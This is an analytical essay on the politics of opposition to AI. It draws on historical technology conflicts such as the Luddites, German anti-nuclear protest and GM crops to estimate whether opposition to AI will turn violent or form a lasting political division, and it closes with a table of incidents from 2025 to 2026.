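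Forecasters call a set of comparable past cases a reference class. The base rate is the share of those cases in which a given event, such as a killing, occurred. Forecasters start with the base rate and adjust it for whatever makes the new case different.

### Machine breakers in England

The Luddites were English textile workers who broke machines between 1811 and 1816. Knitters in the Midlands had worked on knitting frames for generations, and objected mainly to employers who used the frames to make shoddy goods or hired untrained workers. Cloth finishers in Yorkshire feared machines that could do their work with far fewer people. Trade unions were illegal, and the historian Eric Hobsbawm described machine-breaking as "collective bargaining by riot".

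The government sent about 12,000 soldiers against the Luddites, and in 1812 Parliament made frame-breaking a capital crime. Luddites murdered a mill owner that year, and guards and soldiers shot several attackers. In January 1813 the authorities in York hanged 17 men. The movement did not produce a political party or a limit on machinery.

The Swing riots of 1830 to 1832 were much larger, with more than 3,000 incidents across 45 counties. Farm labourers and village craftsmen set fires, confronted officials and attacked 514 threshing machines in the second half of 1830 alone. Threshing, which separates grain from its husk, had provided up to half of a labourer's winter income. A horse-powered machine made each worker about five times as productive.

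In *Rage against the Machines*, Caprettini and Voth (2020) tested whether threshing machines caused the unrest. They searched newspaper advertisements and farming surveys for mentions of the machines and compared the locations with records of riots in 9,674 parishes. The chance of a riot was 13.6 percent in parishes with no recorded machine and 26.1 percent in parishes with at least one.

That comparison can't prove cause and effect. Farmers who expected trouble may have avoided the machines, for example, which would make the effect look too small. Caprettini and Voth therefore used differences in soil. The early machines were profitable only for wheat, and farmers grew less wheat on heavy clay, so parishes with more clay had fewer machines for reasons unrelated to the labourers' mood. These parishes had fewer riots in 1830 to 1832, but not in earlier decades. By this method, each extra machine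 led to between 6.4 and 6.6 more riots.

Those numbers are per recorded machine, and the records missed most of the machines. Rioters attacked threshing machines in 320 parishes, but only 36 of those parishes appear in the advertisements. If that share is typical, there were about nine machines for every one recorded, and the effect falls to roughly 0.7 riots per machine, which is still large.

Even so, about three-quarters of the parishes with a recorded machine had no riot. In the half of parishes closer to manufacturing towns, where labourers could look for other work, the link between machines and riots was a third as strong as in the more distant half. The link was also stronger where landowners had enclosed the common land on which labourers used to keep animals. Caprettini and Voth call these two results suggestive because they rest on simple correlations. A bad harvest and news of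 revolutions in France and Belgium also contributed to the unrest.

The army put down the riots, and a special commission passed 252 death sentences, of which the authorities carried out 19. The rioters killed nobody. The riots may have delayed the spread of the machines. According to the abstract of the 2017 working paper, also called *Rage Against the Machines*, adoption of new technology and patenting slowed for decades in the affected areas. That result deserves little weight because the published article does not repeat it. Other research links the riots to the Reform Act of 1832, which extended the vote, though not to most farm labourers.

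### Did open political systems make nuclear protest calmer?

Unlike the machine breakers, opponents of nuclear power could vote, sue and form parties. Herbert Kitschelt's *Political Opportunity Structures and Political Protest* (1986) compared how opponents in four democracies used these options. Honda's *Political Process Approach* (1997) explains that Kitschelt classified each country in two ways.

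Access is how easily outsiders can influence decisions. It is greater where several parties voice new demands, the legislature is independent of the government, and interest groups compete freely instead of bargaining through a few official bodies. Capacity is the state's ability to carry out its decisions. It is greater where administration is centralised, the government has more control over the economy, and the courts are less independent.

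| Country | Access | Capacity | Expected form of protest | Expected policy gains | Expected pressure to change the political system |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden | Open | Strong | Through official channels | Large | Low |
| United States | Open | Weak | Through official channels | Small | Low |
| France | Closed | Strong | Confrontation | Small | High |
| West Germany | Closed | Weak | Confrontation | Small | High |

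The reasoning is that people will lobby, petition and vote if they can get a hearing, and will otherwise occupy building sites and found new parties. Kitschelt noted that student movements of the late 1960s had also been more militant in France and West Germany than in Sweden or the United States. But the anti-nuclear movements recruited some of the same people, so this is not fully independent evidence.

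The theory does less well elsewhere. *Political Frames and Legal Activity* found considerable anti-nuclear litigation in France, West Germany and the United States, so protesters in closed systems used official channels too. Rucht, in *Campaigns, skirmishes and battles*, compared three of the four countries and concluded that the concept was too simple to explain the variety of groups and tactics. Honda argues that a fixed classification can't explain why a movement changes over time. The theory also predicted small policy gains in West Germany, yet Kitschelt himself writes in his notes that West Germany, like Sweden, retreated from an all-out commitment to nuclear power.

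Kolb, in *Explaining the Political Outcomes of Social Movements*, objected that most comparisons had used some or all of the same four countries, and studied 18 instead. For each country, Kolb estimated what share of its intended reactors had been lost to cancellations or closures before the Chernobyl accident in 1986, leaving out plants that shut for purely technical or economic reasons. Three conditions went with larger losses:

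- Political leaders disagreed about nuclear power.
- Public opinion was more hostile to it.
- Opponents were trying to keep nuclear power out of the country, and did not have to reverse an existing programme.

The strength of the protest movement made no clear difference. The openness of the political system made a clear difference only when Kolb excluded Denmark, Ireland, Luxembourg and Norway, which never introduced nuclear power. Kolb's explanation is that a government that has spent little on a technology can give it up to avoid a fight, but once it has invested heavily, opponents can only obstruct the technology, and they need courts, referendums or regional governments with the power to block it.

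Kolb classifies West Germany's political system as among the most open and Sweden's as relatively closed, the reverse of Kitschelt's classification. They differ partly because Kolb counts strong courts and federalism as access, while Kitschelt counts independent courts and decentralised administration as limits on the state's capacity. They agree more about what happened than about how to classify the countries. Resources for the Future's *The Nuclear Power Controversy in Western Europe* also credits the courts and the federal system with helping German opponents to delay nuclear power.

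With only 18 countries, Kolb could not separate the effects of the three conditions, which tended to occur together. But *The Conflict over Nuclear Energy*, a later comparison that included public opinion, protest and Green parties, also argues that neither critical public opinion nor large protests are enough to change policy. Widespread worry about AI is therefore weak evidence that governments will restrict it. Disagreement among politicians and within the industry is a better sign, and both kinds of disagreement already exist over AI.

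Like the Danish opponents of nuclear power, safety advocates who want to stop companies from building superintelligence oppose something that has not yet been built. People who want to withdraw AI systems already in use face a harder task, and growing investment in AI makes both tasks harder.

Neither nuclear power nor climate change started as a dispute between left and right. Kolb, drawing on Kitschelt's earlier work, reports that a party's position on nuclear power depended more on whether it was in government, with governing parties tending to favour it and opposition parties to criticise it. Chueri and Törnberg found a similar pattern in parliamentary speeches about AI and jobs.

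### From a building site to the German government

In February 1975, opponents of a planned reactor at Wyhl, near the French border, occupied its building site. They stayed for nine months, according to Milder's *The New Watch on the Rhine*. Farmers, wine growers, scientists and middle-class people from nearby cities took part, and French and Swiss protesters joined them.

The wine growers worried at first about their livelihoods. *Between Grassroots Protest and Green Politics* reports that the coalition grew when local people came to believe officials had behaved improperly and began to see the reactor as a question about democracy. Kitschelt cites many case studies in which secretive decisions by local elites reliably predicted protest. Residents of Box Elder County, Utah, made a similar complaint about their data centre in 2026.

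Opponents of the planned nuclear plant at Wyhl, in West Germany, won more slowly than some accounts suggest. DW's *40 years of German anti-nuclear action* says that the plans were dropped in 1975, but Science for the People's *Atomkraft—Nein Danke*, a sympathetic account from the time, describes a court decision in March 1977 that required changes to the design. Litigation delayed the plant, but an appeals court approved it in 1982, and it was the state government that then shelved it. The court's approval fits Kitschelt's observation that appeals courts in West Germany and the United States had never permanently revoked a nuclear licence.

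Protesters elsewhere tried to copy the Wyhl occupation, but the police had also learned from it. Attempts at Brokdorf and Grohnde in northern Germany turned into pitched battles, and both reactors eventually went into operation. These protests were more violent than the largely peaceful one at Wyhl, but that may not be why they failed, since the authorities in the north were better prepared from the start.

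In the 1980s, protests against a planned nuclear fuel reprocessing plant at Wackersdorf, Bavaria, turned into riots. DW's *Germany's love-hate relationship with nuclear* reports several deaths among protesters and public employees, and hundreds of injuries. Construction stopped in 1989. The movement claimed victory, but the companies had also found a cheaper option in France.

Many activists from Wyhl later joined the Greens, and some helped found the party, according to the state education service Landesbildungsserver Baden-Württemberg. Opponents of nuclear power had a reason to start a party, since all the established parties had originally supported the technology. The Greens formed nationally in 1980 and won their first seats in the federal parliament in 1983 with 5.6 percent of the vote, which was enough because German parties need only 5 percent to win a share of the seats.

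Kitschelt's theory predicts this outcome for a closed political system, but the Greens drew on the peace, women's and wider environmental movements as well as the conflict over nuclear power. Together these gave the party a social base and a shared outlook, two of the elements of a lasting cleavage. Opposition to one technology would probably have been too narrow a foundation.

Germany's coalition of Social Democrats and Greens agreed with the energy companies in 2001 to phase out nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government postponed the phase-out in 2010, which led to mass protests, then reversed course after the Fukushima accident in 2011. Few people wanted to reopen the dispute afterwards, according to a book from the Württembergische Landesbibliothek, a state library. Even the nuclear industry's main lobby group stopped questioning the phase-out in public. The last three reactors closed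 in April 2023, 48 years after the occupation of Wyhl.

The Fukushima accident triggered Germany's final decision to give up nuclear power. Other countries kept their reactors after the accident, but Germany had an anti-nuclear movement that was ready to use it. In Dialogue Earth's *How Germany learned to hate nuclear power*, the sociologist Dieter Rucht says the movement lasted because it had a network of organisations, newspapers, training centres and experts, and held regular protests against a waste site at Gorleben. If AI follows this pattern, safety advocates could spend years with few results and then win a great deal after a serious accident.

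The American anti-nuclear movement produced no comparable party, although utilities stopped ordering new reactors in the late 1970s as costs rose and demand for electricity slowed. Piazza and Perretti (2019) found that protest increased after companies cancelled reactors. These substantial victories seem to have encouraged activists to continue, and cancelled data centres could encourage opponents of AI in the same way.

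The Basque separatist group ETA killed five people who worked on a nuclear plant between 1978 and 1982. ETA was already fighting for independence when it took up the local grievance against the plant, and most of the plant's opponents protested peacefully. In France, a protester died in 1977 when police used grenades against a demonstration. A study that looks only at Germany could easily miss these deaths.

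### Crops, laboratories and phone masts

Seed companies began selling GM crops on a large scale in 1996. European environmental groups, consumer groups and small farmers campaigned against them, and activists destroyed test fields in Britain and France. Supermarkets removed GM ingredients from their own-brand products. The European Union approved no new GM crops from 1998 to 2004, and it then required labels on food containing them. A 2015 law let member states ban the growing of GM crops, and most did so in all or part of their territory.

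American farmers adopted the same GM crops quickly, and shoppers ate them with little protest. It helped European opponents that the first GM foods offered shoppers no obvious benefit, so shoppers lost little by refusing them. People who use a chatbot every day would have more to give up. The dispute caused no deaths in Europe, but in 2007 an activist and a security guard died in a clash at a company's test site in Brazil, where the conflict was also about land.

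The campaign against animal research is much older, and Britain first regulated animal experiments in 1876. Charities have since won tighter rules, including a European ban on the sale of cosmetics tested on animals. Small secret groups have also attacked property. HSToday's *Eco-Radicalism, Insurrectionary Anarchism, and Eco-Fascism* counts more than 189 acts of vandalism and arson by the Animal Liberation Front and the Earth Liberation Front over three decades, with no deaths. The count includes targets such as a ski resort, so it overstates the number of attacks on laboratories.

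HSToday says these two groups took care not to kill anyone, although they caused nearly $43 million in damage within six years. It links their decline in the United States to the government's campaign against domestic terrorism after 2001. Britain and the United States also passed laws to protect laboratories and their suppliers from intimidation. Political parties for animals have appeared in several countries. The Dutch one has held seats in parliament since 2006, but it campaigns on farming and the environment as well as animal experiments.

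Theodore Kaczynski, the "Unabomber", killed three people in the United States in a bombing campaign that began in 1978. He opposed industrial society as a whole and belonged to no movement, so the killings weren't part of any of the six conflicts. A lone attacker can kill people over technology even without an organised dispute.

In spring 2020, a false theory spread online that 5G signals caused or worsened Covid-19. People set fire to dozens of masts in Britain and the Netherlands, some of which had no 5G equipment, and abused telephone engineers. The attacks mostly stopped within months. They had no lasting organisation behind them and led to no new political party or law.

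### The six conflicts compared

In the table, "Who stood to lose" means the people or animals that the technology harmed or, according to its opponents, would harm.

| Conflict | Stakes | Who stood to lose | Organisation | State response | Worst violence | Duration | What it left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luddites | Wages, skilled work | Textile workers | Secret local groups | Troops, executions | Murder of a mill owner; attackers shot | 5 years | No party; no limits on machines |
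| Swing riots | Winter work | Farm labourers | Local crowds | Troops, 252 death sentences | Widespread arson; one labourer shot | 2 years | No party; indirect pressure for electoral reform |
| Nuclear power | Safety, land, democracy | People near the sites | Local groups, national networks, parties | Police, courts, later concessions | Killings by ETA; deaths at protests | 48 years in Germany | Green parties; laws to end nuclear power in some countries |
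| GM crops | Food safety, control of seeds | Small farmers, consumers | Campaign groups, farmers' unions | Prosecutions, then restrictions | Two deaths in Brazil | About 20 years in Europe | No new party; approval rules, labels and bans |
| Animal research | Suffering of animals | Animals | Charities, small secret groups | Regulation, laws against intimidation | Arson and bombs, no known killings | More than a century | Small animal parties; limits on experiments |
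| 5G masts | False health fears | No identifiable group | Loose online groups | Police, removal of online posts | Arson, assaults on engineers | Months | Neither a party nor a law |

Only the nuclear conflict helped to create a party that later governed a large country, Germany. The German movement had durable local groups, opponents whom no established party represented, and an electoral system that helps small parties win seats. The United States has durable local groups opposing data centres, but its electoral system does not help small parties. An American movement against AI is therefore more likely to capture part of an existing party than to found a successful new one.

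The conflicts over nuclear power, GM crops and animal research all left lasting legal limits on the technology. All three went on for decades and involved legal organisations that could negotiate, sue and lobby. The three conflicts that left no such limits were short and had no permanent organisation. However, the longer-lived movements may have survived partly because they succeeded, since a movement that wins something finds it easier to raise money and keep its members.

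People died in four of the six conflicts. The clearest cases of deliberate killing by opponents of a technology are the Luddites' murder of a mill owner and ETA's attacks. Many of the other deaths happened when crowds met soldiers, police or armed guards. The campaign against animal research involved many attacks but no known killings, so the number of attacks is a poor guide to the number of deaths. Six conflicts are not enough evidence to establish the general causes of escalation.

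### How well do these cases fit AI?

People remember conflicts that were violent or changed the law, so any list drawn from memory will contain too many of them. All six conflicts included at least three attacks on people or property in a single year, the threshold for scattered violence in the AI forecast. This is weak evidence of how often conflicts over technology turn violent, because the 5G dispute is on the list only because of the arson.

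Quieter controversies are easy to find. In 1976, Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended some research with recombinant DNA, which combines genes from different organisms, and then allowed it to resume under local rules. In vitro fertilisation caused moral alarm in the 1970s and is now routine in many countries. If historians found 18 more controversies in which nobody died (an invented number), the share with deaths would fall from four in six to four in 24. The base rates for parties and lasting laws would probably fall too, though the DNA dispute shows that a quiet controversy can also leave rules in place.

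Kolb's study shows how much the choice of cases can change a conclusion. Openness looked decisive in comparisons of the same few famous countries, but its effect disappeared when Kolb included the small countries that never introduced nuclear power. Kolb still had to leave out eight countries for lack of good studies in English. Researchers can also miss violence because of such gaps, as the deaths in Brazil suggest, but this error is probably smaller than the bias towards famous conflicts.

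Six cases are also too few to rule out war. If one in three technology conflicts led to war, there would still be about a 9 percent chance of finding no wars in six cases. The cases are not fully independent either, since Green parties that grew out of the nuclear dispute later helped to restrict GM crops.

AI also differs from these technologies in ways that affect the estimates.

Threshing machines replaced one seasonal task, while AI could affect many occupations at once. Caprettini and Voth's results suggest that unrest is worse when displaced workers cannot find other work, so widespread job losses would raise the risk of both violence and a lasting political division. They also point out that social unrest over job-replacing technology has been rare so far. If AI creates good new jobs or displaces workers gradually, the danger will be smaller than the English cases suggest. AI's wide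 range of uses also gives it many satisfied users, which makes a general ban less likely than it was for GM crops in Europe.

The first threshing machine appeared 44 years before the Swing riots, and the German anti-nuclear movement took 26 years to get from the Wyhl protests to an agreed exit from nuclear power. AI is changing much faster. This raises the risk of unrest because workers have less time to adjust, but it also makes lasting limits less likely, because companies and governments may have invested too much to turn back by the time a movement is strong enough to stop them. A sudden accident could partly make up for opponents' lack of time by quickly bringing them support that would otherwise take decades to build.

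Some safety advocates believe that AI could kill everyone, and a few people might use that belief to justify violence. This raises the estimate for attacks, but probably not by much, because many opponents of nuclear power also feared mass death and nearly all of them protested peacefully. The effect on lasting political division is less certain, because AI is not among the most important issues for most voters who consider extinction likely.

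The Luddites had no legal unions, most Luddites and Swing rioters could not vote, and the state sent soldiers against them and hanged some of them. Opponents of AI in today's democracies can sue, organise and vote officials out of office, and the police there rarely fire on crowds. These differences are reasons to expect fewer deaths and more lasting laws, so the conflict over nuclear technology is a better guide to AI in these countries than either the Luddites or the Swing riots.

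## Will the division over AI last?

A political division lasts when it combines a social group, a shared outlook and organisations. The dispute over AI already has well-funded organisations, but only a partly formed outlook and hardly any stable social base. For now, the existing parties are more likely to absorb the dispute than to be reordered by it, although large and visible job losses could change that.

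### Do winners and losers form stable groups?

In the United States, the places where AI could change the most jobs lean Democratic. *The political geography of AI exposure*, a Brookings Institution report (Muro, Jones and Methkupally, 2026), estimated each county's exposure from its mix of occupations and from data on how people use Anthropic's model Claude. It gave double weight to uses in which Claude completes a task with little human input. Of the 100 most exposed counties, 62 voted Democratic in 2024, compared with fewer than one in five of all counties.

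This does not make exposed workers a Democratic bloc. Muro and colleagues attribute the pattern to where people work. Programmers and marketers cluster in cities that vote Democratic for older reasons, such as education, and county results don't show how the exposed workers themselves voted. The differences between places are also modest. Exposure is 10 to 11 percent in states such as Mississippi and Wyoming, and 13 to 17 percent in states such as Massachusetts and California. Bloom and Makridis found a similarly small gap between individual Democrats and Republicans, whose occupations had average exposure scores of 0.46 and 0.43 in late 2025.

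Exposure is also a poor predictor of who loses. *Nine Raters, One Index* (2025) ranked British jobs by their exposure to generative AI, using ratings from nine language models. Higher managers, professionals and technical workers averaged the 69th percentile, while a group that included machine operatives and customer service workers averaged the 14th. Earlier automation mostly affected routine manual and clerical work.

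Yet the American job losses so far have been in office support and especially customer service. An updated version of *Advancing AI Capabilities and Evolving Labor Outcomes* (2025) compares occupations by how much their exposure to AI grew between early 2023 and early 2026. For each standard deviation of that increase, the number of workers under 30 fell by about 8 percent, or 10 percent among those without a college degree. Total employment in exposed occupations did not change significantly.

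Young call-centre workers are a weak basis for a lasting political group, because many will change occupations and all will grow older. The professionals whose jobs are most exposed to AI may lose work or earn more by using it, and most can't yet know which. Chueri and Törnberg suggest that stable groups of people who lose out from AI may not yet exist on a large enough scale to organise politics. In the parliamentary speeches they studied, compensation for lost work made up only 2.3 percent of the proposed responses.

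### How imports and robots changed votes

Economic losses can change votes for many years. *Importing Political Polarization?* (Autor, Dorn and colleagues, 2020) studied the surge in American imports from China after 2000. The researchers measured how heavily each local labour market had specialised in the industries that faced new competition. They isolated the part of the surge that came from China's growing capacity to export, so that changes in American demand would not distort the result.

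Between 2002 and 2016, the chance of electing a conservative Republican to Congress rose by 13 percentage points more in districts at the 75th percentile of exposure than in districts at the 25th. The Republican share of the presidential vote rose by about one point more in the more exposed counties. Both estimates are only marginally significant, but one point can decide a close election.

The people who lost from trade did not all move in the same political direction. In counties without a White majority, the same difference in trade exposure raised the chance of electing a liberal Democrat by 21.5 points. One possible explanation is that economic hardship strengthens the group identities people already have. If AI has the same effect, displaced workers could become angrier without joining a common side.

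*Individual vulnerability to industrial robot adoption increases support for the radical right* (Anelli, Colantone and Stanig, 2021) found that people in western Europe who were more exposed to industrial robots tended to support the radical right more, even after accounting for other causes such as nativism, cultural traditionalism and globalisation. The study measured exposure by combining the occupations a person would probably have held before automation, how easily machines could do that work, and how fast the country adopted robots. Using past occupations matters because robots may already have pushed people out of the most vulnerable jobs.

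Job losses matter more politically when they are concentrated in one place. Suppose 10,000 people lose their jobs in a county with 50,000 workers, or one worker in five (the numbers are invented). Shops lose customers, house prices fall, and the county has less tax revenue for schools, so even people who kept their jobs share the grievance. They also share a member of Congress. If the same 10,000 losses are spread over 100 such counties, one worker in 500 loses a job in each, and most of those who do may never meet another person in the same position.

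Autor and colleagues argue similarly that trade's losses fell heavily on factory towns and less-educated men, while technological change has affected both wealthy cities and factory towns. Colantone adds, according to Bocconi University, that imports led to the decline of entire industrial districts, whereas firms that adopt robots tend to grow and could help pay for redistribution. AI's effects look even more scattered, though call-centre towns and cities that depend on one large office employer could be exceptions.

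The evidence conflicts on which way AI shifts votes. *The Electoral Consequences of AI Adoption* (Antoniades, Balcazar and colleagues, 2025) used job advertisements to estimate how much AI had raised demand for labour in American counties between 2020 and 2024. An increase of one standard deviation raised the Democratic presidential vote 3.4 points above what it would otherwise have been. The effect was about five points in Republican-leaning areas and two in Democratic strongholds.

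These gains apparently came from AI hiring, not from a backlash. Some voters apparently rewarded the party in power for a stronger local economy, and the new jobs attracted educated workers who already leaned left. The first effect helped Democrats because they held the presidency, so it could help Republicans in 2028. *The Political Economy of Artificial Intelligence* instead links exposure to AI in western Europe with more support for the mainstream right and less support for redistribution, the left and the populist right. A political cleavage requires a group that leans the same way from one election to the next, and workers exposed to AI don't yet do so.

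### Could views on AI become an identity?

A threat to people's work can also threaten their sense of who they are. In *What is Work For?*, Jacobs (2026) surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. About a quarter of workers valued their job mainly for the pay, a third for its own sake, and the rest for community or status. One in five would keep working even if offered a guaranteed income of 120 percent of their salary.

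People who worked mainly for pay initially had the most negative view of AI's political effects. But among workers who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry, those who worked mainly for other reasons became more pessimistic about politics and more likely to think the system was rigged. The study can't show that fear of AI caused this, since people who are already pessimistic may also expect the worst from technology. If fear of AI was the cause, many displaced workers could still feel aggrieved after a government replaced their incomes.

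These motives are spread evenly across income groups and between white-collar and blue-collar workers. The grievance could therefore be very broad, but the people who share it have few ways to recognise each other. A miner who loses a job knows which community shares the loss, whereas a translator and a bookkeeper who both miss a sense of purpose might not think they have anything in common.

**Refusing to use AI** could become a more visible identity. Some artists and writers advertise their work as made without AI, and refusers can find each other through what they buy and whom they hire. Vegetarians show that an identity based on refusal can last. The share of Americans who call themselves vegetarian has stayed at about one in 20 for more than two decades, though neither party depends on them. The Old Order Amish have limited their use of technology for much longer, but they have a church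 and close communities that make and enforce the rules. Most people who avoid AI have no such church or community. Companies are also building AI into ordinary software, which makes refusal harder to sustain and harder for others to see.

**Religious objection** has stronger foundations because religious communities already exist. Pope Leo XIV said in 2025 that he chose his name partly because Leo XIII had responded to the industrial revolution, and that AI now posed a similar challenge to human dignity and labour. The Catholic Church wants moral limits on AI but does not ask its members to avoid it. Its influence could still divide Republicans. Saunders reports that Peter Thiel, who funded JD Vance's campaigns, has worried that Vance is too close to the pope on these questions. But American Catholics vote for both parties, so their church is more likely to create dissent within each party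 than to unite Catholics behind one.

**The belief that AI should succeed humanity** has few open supporters. The computer scientist and Turing Award winner Richard Sutton argued in 2023 that people should prepare for succession by AI rather than resist it. This is close to the outlook of De Garis's Cosmists, but most accelerationists instead promise cures, growth and national strength. The belief may matter more to the accelerationists' opponents, because a campaign can use a few quotations from prominent researchers to persuade religious voters and trade unionists that they face a common enemy.

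Education could connect AI to an identity that already affects how people vote. The political scientist Saunders argues that AI threatens the value of a college degree, and with it the identity of many Democrats. Saunders contrasts this with a Republican dispute over electricity bills, which a better deal might settle. However, Saunders also notes that older Democrats are more hostile to AI than younger ones, whose degrees it arguably threatens more. Dislike of the rich men who own AI companies may explain at least as much of Democrats' hostility.

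### Which organisations would outlast an election?

Super PACs are good at spending money, but they struggle to sustain loyalty because they have no members, hold no local meetings and can close when a few donors lose interest. Leading the Future has enough money left to return in 2028, but that is not evidence that anyone besides its donors would care if it closed.

Permanent funds are more durable because they can survive election defeats. The Future of Life Institute received cryptocurrency worth about $665 million in 2021, which can support campaigners through years of losses. On the other side, AI companies will still have a financial reason to lobby, whatever happens to their super PACs. Money can therefore sustain both factions for a decade, but money alone cannot give either a mass following.

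Unions once connected workplace grievances to political parties, but only about one in ten American workers now belongs to a union, down from roughly a third in the 1950s. Stanig told PsyPost that the decline of unions may partly explain why European workers responded to automation by moving to the radical right, a suspicion the researchers still planned to test. Unions also disagree about AI. Writers' unions want limits on it, while construction unions often welcome the work of building data centres.

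Unlike super PACs, churches and local anti-data-centre groups have members who know each other and meet between elections. But churches have many other purposes, and a local group may never take a position on frontier AI. A major party is still the organisation most capable of turning the dispute into a lasting division.

### How can one issue reorder the parties?

Edward Carmines and James Stimson's *Issue Evolution* (1989) explains how race changed the American party system. In the 1950s the parties in Congress did not differ clearly on civil rights, and many Republicans were more liberal than Southern Democrats. The 1958 elections added liberal Democrats from outside the South to the Senate. In 1964 President Lyndon Johnson signed the Civil Rights Act, which his Republican challenger, Barry Goldwater, opposed. Activists moved to the party that shared their views, voters began to see a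 clear difference, and party loyalties then changed gradually over many years.

Few issues reorder the parties. Carmines and Stimson call those that do "issue evolutions", and distinguish them from issues that extend an existing conflict and issues that get attention for a while and then fade. To reorder the parties, an issue must cut across the old division and stay prominent long enough for voters to respond. It also helps if voters can react to the issue without technical knowledge, which is easier with "Should machines replace us?" than with a question about how much computing power should require a licence.

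The sequence can also begin below the national leadership. Eric Schickler's *Racial Realignment* (2016) found that many Northern Democratic voters and state parties had embraced civil rights by the mid-1940s, long before 1964. A forecaster who watches only presidential candidates could therefore miss the start of a realignment over AI.

The existing parties may instead absorb the issue. AI would become one more reason for Democrats to distrust corporations and for Republicans to distrust regulators, but few people would change party over it. The economist Arnold Kling, whose argument Saunders discusses, expects activists on the left to add opposition to AI to the causes they already support. Saunders accepts that this describes ordinary voters today. Among donors and policy staff, however, AI has put parts of the labour left and the populist right on the same side, against other members of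 their own parties.

A division over AI can also last if the existing party divide absorbs it. Democrats and Republicans could disagree about AI for 20 years without AI becoming a separate cleavage, because people would vote on their older loyalties and adopt the view of AI that matches them.

### Would proportional representation make a difference?

A new party has a much better chance in countries that allocate seats in proportion to votes. If a party opposed to advanced AI won 6 percent of the vote, spread evenly across the country, it would take about nine of the 150 seats in the Dutch lower house and none in the US House of Representatives. An American movement has to win primaries in a major party and then share that party with people who care mostly about other issues.

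Japan uses both methods to elect its lower house, with 289 of the 465 seats in single-member districts and 176 proportional, according to Xinhua's *Japan's ruling bloc, DPFP agree to cut 31 lower house seats* (2026). Team Mirai, which the AI engineer Takahiro Anno founded in May 2025 to bring digital technology into democracy, holds 11 lower-house seats. Anno had earlier won an upper-house seat through the national proportional vote. So a party can grow quickly from enthusiasm for technology as well as from opposition to it. But in October 2026 three larger parties agreed to cut 31 proportional seats, and six opposition parties objected that this would favour large parties.

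A new party can win seats and still lose its issue to a larger party. Bonnie Meguid's research on western Europe found that small parties tend to lose votes when large ones adopt their positions. Proportional systems are therefore more likely to produce a visible but small AI party. In the United States, a faction that captured one of the two main parties could divide the whole country over AI.

### The case for a lasting division

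The dispute has no natural end because developers keep releasing new AI systems, and each one can reopen arguments about jobs, safety and control. Opponents of a nuclear reactor, by contrast, can win when the government cancels it. Neither side of the AI dispute can expect a single law to settle it, and both have donors who can afford to keep funding them.

Young adults could give the division a base that it lacks today. Employment has already fallen among young workers in occupations exposed to AI, and young adults are more likely than older people to expect AI to harm the country. Political attachments formed in early adulthood often persist. If people who struggled to find a first job in the 2020s still blame AI when they are 40, they could form a political generation despite living in different places and doing different work.

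A severe shock might speed this up. Saunders cites the political scientist Andy Hall's argument that a real populist backlash would require unemployment to rise by about two percentage points, with a clear story that AI was responsible. That story would be hard to establish, because politicians would also blame interest rates, tariffs or each other. But if most people did blame AI, that shared explanation could help unite people who had suffered losses in different places, partly making up for their not living in the same town.

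### The case against, and the effect of mass use

The main weakness of that argument is that many people are on both sides of the dispute. An office worker may fear being replaced by AI, use it every day and own shares in the companies that build it through a pension. A person's job, friends and party often give them conflicting reasons to support or oppose AI, whereas in the old class and religious divisions these influences pushed them toward the same side.

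Some accelerationists expect everyday use to end opposition to AI. The car is a precedent. Farmers in parts of the United States campaigned against early motorists, who frightened horses and damaged roads, but many farmers became enthusiastic owners once cheap models arrived. City Journal argues that AI will win people over by giving them abilities they could not previously afford. It cites a study in which customer-support agents with an AI assistant resolved 14 percent more issues per hour, and the least experienced agents resolved 34 percent more.

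But customer service is also where young workers' employment has fallen most clearly. A tool can make a beginner much better at a job and still reduce the number of beginners an employer needs. Heavy users are less pessimistic than non-users, but optimists may simply be more willing to try AI. Nationally, use and concern have risen together. Similarly, billions of people adopted social media, and politicians in both American parties still campaign against the companies that run it.

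Mass use will probably weaken demands for a general ban, but it is much less likely to weaken demands for regulation, which heavy users already support. A dispute over rules, which the existing parties can absorb fairly easily, therefore seems more likely than a social division between people who use AI and people who refuse it.

### What to look for by 2030

The United States will have held another presidential election and another set of midterms by the end of 2030. The table lists the results that would show whether the division over AI has become a new political cleavage, been absorbed by the parties, or been a temporary controversy.

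| Observation | New cleavage | Absorption | Temporary controversy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Surveys that follow the same voters | Views on AI predict who later changes party | Party predicts who later changes their view of AI | Neither predicts the other |
| Contested primaries in 2028 and 2030 | Candidates win on AI against their party's leaders | Nearly all nominees take their party's side | Candidates seldom mention AI |
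| Organisations in 2029, a year without federal elections | Groups devoted to AI have many paying members and local branches | Party organisations and their usual allies do most of the campaigning | Super PACs close and local groups disband |
| Feelings towards people on the other side of the AI dispute | Hostile even within the same party | Hostile mainly towards the other party | Mostly indifferent |
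| Response to large job losses blamed on AI | Displaced workers from different regions and races move to the same side | Democrats and Republicans blame different culprits | Voters punish the party in power, then move on |

A loud reaction at a party convention would be less informative. Kling predicts that delegates at the 2028 Democratic convention will boo anyone who speaks in favour of AI. They may well do so, but they would also boo if the existing party divide had simply absorbed the issue. An analyst told GZERO Media to watch for a politician who comes to dominate either party by emphasising AI, as Donald Trump did with trade. That would be stronger evidence, especially if the politician won over voters from the other party.

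The 2028 presidential vote will also test whether AI hiring helps the left. If the counties that gain the most AI jobs swing towards the Republicans, who now hold the presidency, voters there probably reward whichever party is in power. If they continue to move towards the Democrats in a weak economy as well as a strong one, AI may be creating a more stable group of supporters. Saunders proposes a test for the other side of the dispute: if job losses or data centres provoke a strong backlash and voters still do not divide over AI within one or two elections, the split among donors and policy staff never reached the public.

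## How much violence has there been?

Opponents of AI have committed little violence so far, given how many of them there are. Within a week in April 2026, attackers in the United States targeted the homes of Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, and an Indianapolis councillor who had supported a data centre. Saboteurs in Europe have done much more damage to property, but they usually gave AI as only one of several reasons. The main published accounts report no deaths.

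The table covers November 2025 to September 2026. "Stated" means someone published a claim of responsibility, which could be false or self-serving. "Alleged" means the account of the motive comes from investigators, prosecutors or people who reported a threat. None of the motives listed is based on a verdict.

| Date | Incident | Type | Motive |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | Arson at the building site of an AI data centre in France | Property damage | Stated: surveillance and the war in Gaza |
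| November 2025 | Reported threat to OpenAI employees | Threat | Alleged: opposition to superintelligence |
| January 2026 | Sabotage that cut power to 45,000 homes and 2,000 businesses in Berlin | Property damage | Stated: fossil fuels and AI's use of energy |
| 3 April 2026 | Arrest of a man in Rome accused of preparing terrorist acts | Plot | Alleged: hostility to modern technological society |
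| 6 April 2026 | Shots fired at an Indianapolis councillor's home | Violence against a person | Alleged: opposition to a data centre |
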